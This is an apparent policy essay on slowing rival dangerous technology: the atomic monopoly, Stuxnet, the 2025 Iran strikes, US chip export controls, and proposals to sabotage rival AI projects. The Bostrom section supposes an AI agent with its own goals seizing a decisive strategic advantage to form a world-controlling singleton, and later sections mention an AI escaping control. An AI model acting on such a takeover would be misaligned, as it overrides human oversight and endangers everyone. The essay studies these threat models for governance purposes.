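The United States was militarily weaker than its monopoly suggests. It had few bombs, had trouble assembling and delivering them, and had sent most of its soldiers home. According to Gentile, the Harmon Report, a 1949 military study, estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but might make the population more determined to fight. Meanwhile, the Red Army could have occupied much of Western Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe give rough estimates of millions of Soviet deaths and at least hundreds of thousands among America's allies.

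Even a victory might not have lasted. *How the West Almost Turned the Cold War Hot* recounts a British plan of 1945 for a surprise attack on Soviet forces, made before the first atomic test. The planners warned that even if everything went well, Russia could start fighting again whenever it liked. An atomic campaign would have done more damage, but the victors would still have had to occupy or inspect an enormous country to make sure it did not rebuild.

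Poor intelligence added to the military problem because planners did not know where many of the targets were. The mistaken forecast also made waiting seem safe.

Truman stated his moral objection to preventive war in his memoirs: "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile cautions that Truman was partly reading later ideas about deterrence back into the 1940s, when military plans focused on winning a war. Truman rejected starting a war, but he was evidently willing to kill civilians in one that had already begun, since he had approved the atomic bombing of Japan.

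Domestic politics was also an obstacle to war. Americans were tired of fighting and wanted their troops home, and Congress had little interest in another campaign. Many officials also thought that alliances and economic aid to Europe could contain Stalin with much less sacrifice. We can't tell which obstacle was decisive, since the shortage of forces, the moral objection or public opinion might each have been enough.

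### What an oracle would have changed

If Truman had owned an honest oracle in 1947 and given it all the CIA's files, it would probably have found that the calcium reports and the ore estimates could not both be right, and moved the forecast to 1949 or 1950. It could also have identified a uranium plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow, because shipping papers showed calcium going there. But it could not have located a plant that had left no trace in the files. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes a 1951 paper showing that the CIA was tracking Soviet production of heavy water, one of two materials suitable for a plutonium reactor, without knowing that the Soviets had chosen the other, graphite.

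An oracle might have increased the number of bombs by supplying more efficient designs earlier. The United States tested such designs in 1948, and they got more bombs out of the same plutonium and uranium. But workers would still have had to make the bombs, and the air force would still have needed crews to drop them. Better designs also would not have persuaded European allies to risk occupation or made Truman willing to start a war.

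A correct forecast could have made the United States more willing to start a preventive war. Zaidi and Dafoe think that credible news of Soviet nuclear progress might have rallied support for one. They think a preventive strike would have become realistic with better intelligence and more alarm, perhaps helped by a less war-weary public and a larger army. An oracle could have provided much of the intelligence and some of the alarm, so it would have made a strike more likely, though probably still unlikely.

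Officials would also have had to believe the oracle. In September 1944, two of the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. This was close to the truth, but many in Washington thought the Soviet Union was too backward to do so. According to a popular joke, the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. An oracle with a long record of correct predictions might have overcome this prejudice, but a new one might have been no more persuasive than Bush and Conant.

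A deeper problem with treating the monopoly as a failure of will is that Truman may have been right not to attack. The Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949, and no nuclear war has followed in the 77 years since. The world may have been lucky, but a wise oracle could well have advised against attacking. Truman's refusal is therefore weak evidence about what leaders would do if they had good reason to expect that a rival's success would kill everyone.

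### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom uses the monopoly to ask what a project would do with a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take complete control of the world. As Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* summarises his argument, the United States could in theory have used its lead to create a "singleton", a single power that nobody could challenge. It might have done so by force, or more gently by placing nuclear weapons under a world authority, as Baruch proposed.

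Bostrom explains why human organisations may hold back from using such an advantage. States seldom risk everything they have for a chance of gaining much more. People who seize power together must worry that some of them will later push out the rest. Conquest also kills many people and is expensive. An AI agent with goals of its own might not share the aversion to risk, and as a single agent it would have no factions. He therefore thinks it would be more likely than a government to use the advantage.

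If he is right, a lead is less useful to an oracle's owners than to an AI agent, because the owners still have all the human reasons for hesitating. But he also points out that better technology could make acting on a lead much easier and less harmful. A country would be far more tempted to disarm every other country if it could do so at the press of a button, without hurting anyone. An oracle could help its owners most by finding a method that requires less courage and cruelty, if they could build it in time.

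It is doubtful that thirteen bombs gave the United States a decisive advantage. A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argues that whether they did depends partly on values, because a weapon gives little control to someone unwilling to use it. A credible threat may still give some control, but an oracle's owners would be unwise to count force they would never use as part of their advantage.

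### How AI may differ

Force would be harder to use today because Russia and China can strike American cities with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1947. In a discussion of AI and deterrence published by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, one speaker points out that states have struggled to impose their wishes on nuclear-armed rivals because they fear retaliation. Even a government with a large lead in AI might not dare to bomb a foreign data centre, although it might try sabotage.

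AI could also weaken that protection. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, argues that military technology has so far advanced slowly enough for rivals to secure their ability to retaliate. A country that used AI to automate weapons research might gain decades of progress before its rivals could respond. An oracle, though, would speed up only the design of new weapons.

A Soviet bomb mainly threatened the Soviet Union's enemies, but an AI that nobody can control would also threaten its makers. This difference could make agreement easier, because leaders who understood it would have a selfish reason to stop. However, Zaidi and Dafoe note that the risk of an AI accident is subtler and more theoretical than the risk from a bomb, and the world may not see an AI equivalent of Hiroshima before it has to decide. A demonstration designed with an oracle's help could therefore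 matter more now than it would have in 1946.

Control would be harder in most other respects. Private companies lead AI development, the technology is already valuable throughout the economy, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect verification to be more difficult than for nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, also concludes that traditional arms control is a poor fit. An oracle's owners might therefore face many rivals, whereas Truman faced only one major rival.

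*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that targeted, partial enforcement may be more feasible for superintelligent AI than a single monopoly. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which has much weaker powers than Baruch wanted. Partial controls have helped limit the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, and the world has so far survived their having these weapons. Similar controls on AI would offer much less safety if one uncontrolled AI were enough to destroy the world.

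## Covert sabotage: Stuxnet and the proposal to disable rival AI projects

Truman could hardly have stopped the Soviet bomb by force without starting a war. Covert sabotage is another way to use force, and it lets a government damage a rival's programme and deny responsibility. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malicious software that broke centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the type of uranium used in reactors and, at much higher concentrations, in bombs. Most experts believe the United States and Israel made Stuxnet, though neither has officially admitted it.

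The Stuxnet operation took years. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) describes an early version that was apparently active by late 2007. The largest known losses came about two years later. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), Albright, Brannan and Walrond found from international inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, about 11.5 percent of the 8,692 the plant had at its peak in November 2009.

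Iran's centrifuges were already unreliable, and officials close to the inspectors said up to ten percent could fail in a normal year. Stuxnet may therefore have added about a year's worth of breakages in a few months. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation for the losses, but they could not rule out badly made parts.

Stuxnet hardly hurt uranium output at Natanz. The plant produced low-enriched uranium faster in the months when the centrifuges broke than in the months before. The rate then held steady, although it stayed far below what the machines were designed to achieve. In August 2010, six of the eighteen groups of centrifuges in the worst-hit part of the plant were still idle, but by November Iran had about 1,000 more centrifuges enriching uranium across the whole plant. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839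 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, concludes that the evidence that Stuxnet had any effect is inconclusive and that the attack may even have helped Iran. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, she argues that Iran guarded its plants more carefully afterwards and could progress quietly because the rest of the world thought the programme had suffered a major setback. However, the programme might have grown faster without the attack, so its later growth does not show that the attack had no effect. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, thinks that Stuxnet at best slowed enrichment temporarily, which seems a fair reading of the numbers.

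The attackers may not have wanted more than that. Albright and colleagues write that the attackers failed if they meant to destroy every centrifuge, but may have succeeded for a while if they meant to set Iran back without alerting it. Breaking everything at once would have revealed the attack to the operators. Covert saboteurs have to limit the damage they do in order to stay hidden.

The secret lasted about two and a half years after the early version became active. According to the security consultant Ralph Langner, somebody sent a sample to a public virus-checking site in 2007, but no antivirus company recognised it. Stuxnet later spread to tens of thousands of computers, many of them outside Iran, and security researchers discovered it in June 2010. That November, Iran's president admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. American officials did not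 give journalists a detailed account of their country's part until 2012, about two years after the software's spread had exposed the operation.

### The open strikes of June 2025

Fifteen years after the discovery of Stuxnet, Israel and the United States openly attacked Iran's nuclear programme. Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025 and killed several senior nuclear scientists. On 22 June American forces struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, partly with bombs built to reach deep underground. The attacks did far more damage than Stuxnet had, but officials disagreed about how long they would delay Iran. American intelligence analysts estimated a few months in an early assessment that leaked within days, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years.

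Iran's surviving engineers still knew how to build centrifuges, and Iran may have kept much of its uranium. Before the strikes it had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. After the strikes it suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer check where this uranium was. The strikes gained the attackers time but left them knowing less about what they still had to stop. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of February 2026.

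Iran made its largest cut in centrifuges under the 2015 nuclear deal, when it took about 13,000 out of service, many times the number that Stuxnet broke. The cut did not last either, because the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran gradually expanded its programme again.

After an attack, an AI developer might restore a trained model faster than Iran replaced its centrifuges, because it can keep copies of the model in several countries. Chips are harder to replace, particularly for a developer that cannot buy them freely.

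### How long a group can keep a secret

Sabotage also depends on people keeping quiet. The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of how the chance of a leak grows with the number of people who know a secret and the time they have to keep it. He wanted to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon have come to light. For a group of constant size, his formula is

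*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

Here *L* is the chance that somebody has exposed the secret after *t* years, *N* is the number of people who know it, and *p* is the chance that each of them will leak it in a given year. The chance that nobody leaks it in a year is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which the formula uses as the yearly rate of leaks.

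Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each became public. Edward Snowden revealed the internet surveillance programme PRISM after about six years. Counting all 30,000 employees of the US National Security Agency as knowing about it gives a *p* of 4.09 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same figure. A scandal over unreliable forensic tests at the FBI, with 500 people over six years, gives 245 in a million, 60 times the PRISM figure. Grimes used the lowest rate to be generous to the conspirators.

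Grimes's original paper made a mistake about groups that shrink as their members die. Robbins (2017) explains in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that some of its curves showed the total chance of exposure falling over time, which is impossible because a public fact can't become secret again. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the formula for groups that change in size and kept the one for groups of constant size.

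The table applies it to a team of 100 people and an operation involving 100,000. Two years is one of Yudkowsky's estimates of the lead time, and twenty years stands for a long effort to keep rivals from starting again.

| People who know | Years | Chance of exposure at 4.09 in a million | Chance of exposure at 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.08% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.8% | 38% |
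| 100,000 | 2 | 49% | 86% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

At the lower rate, about 6,350 people could keep a secret for two years with a 5 percent risk of exposure. For five years, the limit falls to 2,521.

The corrected formula still caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, so the first-year risk it gives never exceeds 63 percent, even if a billion people know the secret. The cap makes no practical difference for a small team, but for 100,000 people, using the uncapped number would raise the two-year risk at the lower rate from 49 to 56 percent.

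The data are a much bigger problem. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes looked only at secrets that came out, since nobody can count the ones that stayed hidden. This probably makes his leak rate too high. But he also counted every employee of the agencies involved, which makes the rate too low because most of them knew nothing. Robbins suggests that hundreds or even tens of people may have known about PRISM. If 300 did, the leak rate would be 100 times Grimes's lowest estimate, and the two-year risk for the team of 100 would rise from 0.08 to 7.7 percent.

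The three cases also have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, so they were hiding the study mainly from their patients. Exposure also doesn't always mean failure. As Hagen notes, many conspirators need secrecy only until they have got what they want. Stuxnet could keep damaging centrifuges after somebody had uploaded a sample, because nobody understood what it was.

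The model's general pattern is more reliable than its percentages. Small teams with short jobs have a decent chance of keeping a secret, but very large teams do not. This pattern does not account for discovery by outsiders, which is how the world first learned about Stuxnet.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that states use the threat of sabotage to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" that deters nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the case and answer its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

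The proposal to disable rival AI projects argues that a state with sole control of superintelligent AI could invent weapons fast enough to dominate every other state, and might even make their nuclear forces useless. A state that lost control of such an AI would endanger everyone. Rival states could not rely on promises of good behaviour, so they would have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. A government that expects this may decide that the project is not worth starting.

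The threats rise in steps, and the rival has a chance to back down at each one. A state begins with spying and covert sabotage, moves on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threatens targets unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 survey of possible strategies, suggests that states may drift into this situation by default. The survey adds that the situation would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and had the means to sabotage it.

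Deterrence requires a different kind of secrecy than Stuxnet did. The makers of Stuxnet presumably wanted Iran to blame faulty machines. A state that relies on MAIM wants its rival to know that it can and will attack, but if it reveals how, the rival can repair the weakness. Critch's objection, that developers who expect a forcible shutdown will hurry to act first, applies here too. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without their proposal.

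### Detecting the trigger and acting in time

States need to know when to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest the point at which a rival hands AI research over to AIs entirely, which they call an "intelligence recursion". *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that there is no such clear moment. AI speeds up AI research gradually, so a developer can always take another small step without obviously crossing a line. Foreign spies have to judge this progress from outside, when even developers struggle to predict what their own models will be able to do and often make a model much more capable after its main training.

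Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) also argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat of attack will persuade states to admit inspectors. MIRI considers this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it needs the inspectors to detect. It could threaten other targets until the rival opened its laboratories, but that would be blackmail and the rival might resist.

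Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no state has shut down the American power grid to test them. Governments could discuss particular developments as they arise, and could use a small act of sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far.

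This is a reasonable answer about how to make a threat, but it does not help much with deciding when to carry it out. A government can leave its rival guessing about where the line is, but it still has to judge whether the rival has crossed it. Attacking too early could start a conflict over an ordinary AI project. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise this danger of acting too soon on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the danger is real, but say that it comes with any race to build superintelligence.

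A government that waits for certainty may act too late. MIRI warns that an intelligence recursion could move too fast for anyone to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier limits if the time turned out to be shorter.

Even several months would be short compared with Stuxnet, which was active for about two years before its largest known success. A government would have to prepare an attack long before needing it. Hendrycks and Khoja think that intelligence agencies and cyber forces will prepare without much prompting, since spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt them is already their job. But a prepared cyberattack goes out of date when the target replaces its software or equipment, so the attackers have to keep revising it.

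### Destroying enough computers

A developer can train and run its models on many kinds of hardware in many buildings. MIRI argues that an attacker would struggle to reach all of it before operators noticed and switched off the remaining machines to protect them. Sabotaging a model during training would not achieve much either, because developers watch its performance closely and can restore an earlier copy. Abecassis reports that in the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects, which slows both sides but has never stopped either.

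Destroying a modest share of a developer's chips would delay a training run only a little. If an attack destroyed 11.5 percent of the chips, the same as the share of centrifuges destroyed at Natanz, and the rest worked normally, a run planned for 100 days would take 113. The attacker would have to destroy half the chips to extend the run to 200 days. The real delay could be longer if the attack hit a power supply that all the chips shared, or shorter if the developer had spare capacity.

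Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are much easier to disable than this suggests. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Better protection would take time and money that a developer would rather spend on research.

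In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates with drones, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks disrupted online services in the region, showing that a state far weaker than the United States could put an American company's data centres out of action. But they did not halt the training of leading American models. A large company can shift work out of danger, as Amazon advised its customers to do, so a state trying to stop an AI project would also have to hit the places where the company could move it.

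*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers what happens if developers learn, perhaps with the help of AI, to protect themselves against cyberattacks and other sabotage. States could then threaten them only with missiles, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals take it as preparation for a bid for dominance. This is a lot to ask of a government, because the weak security that allows an honest rival to deter it also allows a thief to steal its models.

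### Whether delay would deter anyone

The threat of delay may not persuade a government that badly wants superintelligence to stop. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. Suppose a state has no chance of success if it stops and a 10 percent chance of escaping sabotage if it continues. If the worst that can happen is losing the project, the state may as well continue.

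A threat to attack assets unrelated to AI would change this calculation. MIRI distinguishes denial, which makes a project likely to fail, from punishment, which makes the state regret the project even if it succeeds. Denial is usually less dangerous, but sabotage probably cannot keep superintelligence from a determined state for long. Deterrence would then have to include the threat of punishment, such as attacks on those unrelated assets, with a much greater risk of war. MIRI acknowledges that cautious leaders might give up a project they thought would probably fail, even if the possible gain was enormous.

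Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can help even if they do not stop a rival. The rival may choose a less dangerous way to develop AI, or divert money from research to security. If it ignores every warning, other states at least learn what it intends. They see MAIM as a way to gain some years for states to agree on inspections. This does not require sabotage to work forever, so Stuxnet's temporary effect is a weaker objection to MAIM than it would be to a plan to stop AI development permanently.

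### Retaliation

Iran could do little to retaliate against the United States for Stuxnet. Jon Lindsay concludes that cyberattacks on this scale are difficult enough to modestly favour strong states over weak ones. China and the United States are much more evenly matched, and both have nuclear weapons. Each could answer an attack on its data centres by attacking the other's data centres, satellites or power grid.

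In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that MAIM can work as nuclear deterrence does, partly because it is often hard to tell who is behind a cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that nuclear deterrence relies on punishing an attack after it happens, while MAIM relies on disabling a project before it succeeds. This requires the saboteur to find the right project, but it doesn't require anyone to identify the saboteur.

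That is correct, but the victim can still work it out, or guess, and retaliate. Rehman and colleagues call the threat to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say these words better describe an attempt to dominate the world with superintelligence, and that sabotage to prevent it would be self-defence. They expect other governments to accept this as they come to understand the danger. Even if they are right about the ethics, the state under attack may disagree, and its opinion matters most for whether the conflict spreads.

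Two of Rehman's co-authors have also proposed seeking safety by making states less afraid of a rival's success. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the Cold War nuclear rivalry and also emphasises resilience. A country that could survive a rival's lead would have less reason to attack. This would do little to reassure anyone who expects the rival's AI to escape control and kill everyone, because no country could survive that.

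### What an oracle would change

An oracle could remove many of the technical obstacles to sabotage. It could speed up the design of an attack, predict which losses would delay a rival most, and warn that the software might spread beyond its target. If Stuxnet took years to make mainly because the engineering was hard, an oracle's advice might have saved much of that time. But the oracle could not have told the makers which equipment Iran had installed, so someone would still have had to find that out. Albright and colleagues note that, if Natanz was the target, the makers must have known things about its equipment that even the international inspectors did not.

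The oracle might also help with secrecy by replacing some of the people who would otherwise need to know. At the higher of Grimes's leak rates, cutting a team from 1,000 people to 100 reduces the two-year risk of exposure from 35 percent to about 5 percent. But the oracle's records would contain the questions, the plan and probably the names of its targets. One employee who copied them could reveal more than almost any member of an ordinary operation, where most people know only their own part. Grimes's formula includes the number of people who can leak a secret, but not how much each of them knows.

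An oracle could support MAIM by helping analysts judge how close a rival was to an intelligence recursion and helping diplomats explain which activities would provoke an attack. It might also devise inspections that reveal dangerous work without exposing trade secrets. Removing these knowledge limits would make deterrence less likely to fail by accident, but the execution limits would remain. Spies would have to collect the evidence, technicians would have to get into the rival's systems, and a president would have to risk war with a nuclear power based on an estimate. If the attack gained only a few months, they would all have to do it again against a more careful opponent. A private company could not legally do any of this itself, since breaking into a competitor's data centre is a crime.

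Rivals would also have reason to fear the oracle itself. An AI that can plan how to disable every foreign AI project is close to the kind of system that MAIM encourages states to sabotage, and foreign spies may be unable to confirm that it only answers questions. Its owners could let inspectors verify this, but the inspectors might then find the plans for disabling rival projects.

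## Chip export controls against Chinese AI developers

A government can also openly hold back foreign AI developers by blocking them from buying the chips they need. The United States has done this to China since October 2022, longer than any other state has openly tried to restrain rival AI developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. Exporters need a BIS licence to sell a restricted chip, and BIS refuses nearly all applications under a "presumption of denial".

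Export controls ought to be a strong measure, since most leading AI developers depend on chips that the American company Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes. The controls need no secrecy or violence, but they do need officials, companies and foreign governments to cooperate for years.

American officials intended the export controls to keep Chinese companies, and through them the Chinese military, behind the United States. This was a more modest aim than a pivotal act, since they were not trying to stop every developer of dangerous AI. The controls are therefore a fairer test of whether a state can slow its rivals than of whether it can stop them.

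### Rules and reversals

The first rule, in October 2022, restricted chips that exceeded limits on both how fast they calculated and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Within about a month Nvidia was legally offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as its restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. BIS dropped the data limit in a rule that took effect in November 2023, but by then Chinese companies had bought many A800s and a faster chip of the same kind, the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the basis of the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025.

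If officials had asked an oracle how Nvidia would respond to the two limits, it would probably have told them, and they could have written a better rule without a new law. But they had the answer anyway once the A800 was on sale, and they still took a year to correct the rule.

The 2023 rule also restricted purchases through foreign subsidiaries. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains, exporters now needed a licence to sell to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company was located. The presumption of denial covered all 22 countries under an American arms embargo, as well as Macau.

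In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for close allies. Companies had until 15 May to comply. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement. Chip companies and allied governments had protested the rule. BIS then took eighteen months to formally repeal it and replace it with new restrictions.

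The retreat also confused exporters about which older rules still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) reports that BIS did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad remained in force. BIS could have settled the question a year earlier with a short notice.

President Trump's administration changed its mind about particular chips too. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits, and in July it said it would grant the licences. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the much more powerful H200. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the amount sold for use in the United States, and requires buyers to prevent unauthorised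 remote use.

The government gave up another rule after six weeks in exchange for a concession from China. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"* (2025) calls this a significant expansion. Ten days later, China announced worldwide controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, each side then agreed to suspend its measure.

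Officials knew how blacklisted companies used subsidiaries to get around export controls, and they had the authority to stop the practice, but they had no way to withstand China's retaliation. An oracle could have predicted the retaliation, since China had already restricted some rare earths that April, but the United States would still have needed years to build enough mines and refineries of its own.

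### How long the gaps stayed open

Each delay in the table runs from the first prominent public report of a gap to the month a rule addressed it. Officials may have known about a gap earlier, so the true delays could be longer.

| Gap | Publicly known | Addressed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's A800, designed to fit the 2022 limits | November 2022 | November 2023 | 12 months |
| Nvidia's H20, designed to fit the 2023 limits | November 2023 | April 2025 | 17 months, then reversed after 3 |
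| TSMC chips reaching the blacklisted company Huawei through a middleman | October 2024 | January 2025 | 3 months |
| Chinese companies renting chips abroad | March 2023 | November 2026 | 44 months |
| No reliable way to trace smuggled chips | June 2023 | Bill before Congress | 42 months so far |

BIS can evidently act within three months. In the Huawei case it already had the authority, and no large American company stood to lose much from the new rule. Nvidia earned money from both chips it had redesigned for China, and data centres abroad bought its chips to rent them out. This suggests that commercial interests explain much of the delay, although five cases are too few to prove it.

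Even the shortest of these delays is long for AI, since the length of task that leading models can do is doubling every few months. BIS has also had to revise its quickest fix through the November 2026 rule, which leaves chip factories fewer ways to show that a chip they make for an unapproved designer is not restricted.

Controls on chipmaking machines also needed allies' agreement. The United States restricted exports of its own equipment in October 2022, but Japan's controls began only in July 2023 and the Netherlands' that September. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in making the machines that print circuits on silicon. Allies are still reluctant. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that the Dutch government has objected, on ASML's behalf, to a bill that would impose American controls on allies' companies if their governments did not act.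 ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China, so even if an oracle explained the danger perfectly, the Dutch would still have to accept a large loss to follow its advice.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers could use restricted chips without importing them. A data centre in Malaysia or Thailand could buy the chips legally, and engineers in Beijing could log in and train a model on them. The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that Chinese AI companies were renting restricted chips through cloud services. BIS asked for public comments on remote access that October. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let BIS control it, but the Senate did not vote on the bill. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes guidance from January 2025 that warned cloud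 companies they might be helping customers break the rules.

Yet renting was still legal in August 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. Congress had written BIS's powers for physical goods, and lawyers doubted that those powers covered computing services. The Commerce Department had also shelved its draft rules, including one to restrict sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

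The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with the legal problem by regulating the chips themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The licence requirement also applies if someone resells the chips later, or if their owner starts serving such customers after buying them.

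The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works with. An H200 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit values, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, so about 760 H200s would reach the threshold. Leading developers train their models on tens of thousands of chips or more. The rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one, so developers cannot evade it by dividing a large system among several buildings.

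A good lawyer or an oracle could have drafted much of this in 2023, so the lack of authority was partly a lack of knowledge. But the solution may be incomplete. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", and BIS still lacks the explicit power over remote access that the House voted to give it. Better drafting also would not have helped while the department was shelving the drafts it had.

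Several embarrassments seem to have changed the politics. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored close to the newest American systems on benchmarks. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and using others through a company in Thailand. Stanciuc reports that the official did not coordinate the accusation with the Commerce Department, whose enforcement staff began a review a few days later. In November a scandal broke over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, lists the new rule among the scandal's repercussions and calls it overdue.

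The rule also came from outside the department that had delayed it. The official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. A specialist quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

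Officials lacked some facts. More than three years after the first reports, the August review was meant to list the countries where Chinese companies rented chips and those where smugglers traded them. An oracle could have identified which records to collect, but people would still have had to collect them, and in 2025 BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

Enforcing the new rule will take more of this work. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Alibaba and ByteDance run such businesses and are also among China's leading AI developers, so inspectors may have to find out what a rented chip is calculating. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, so some rentals could continue until 17 February 2027, almost four years after the Financial Times report.

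### Smuggling and the bills in Congress

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, estimated in 2025 that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

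One remedy is to require chips to report their location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 for a bill to do this in March 2026. That September, industry groups whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google asked congressional leaders to keep the Senate version out of the annual defence bill, arguing that foreign customers would stop trusting American technology. This is a real risk, since buyers might turn to Chinese chips. But the delay came after legislators had understood the problem and agreed on a solution.

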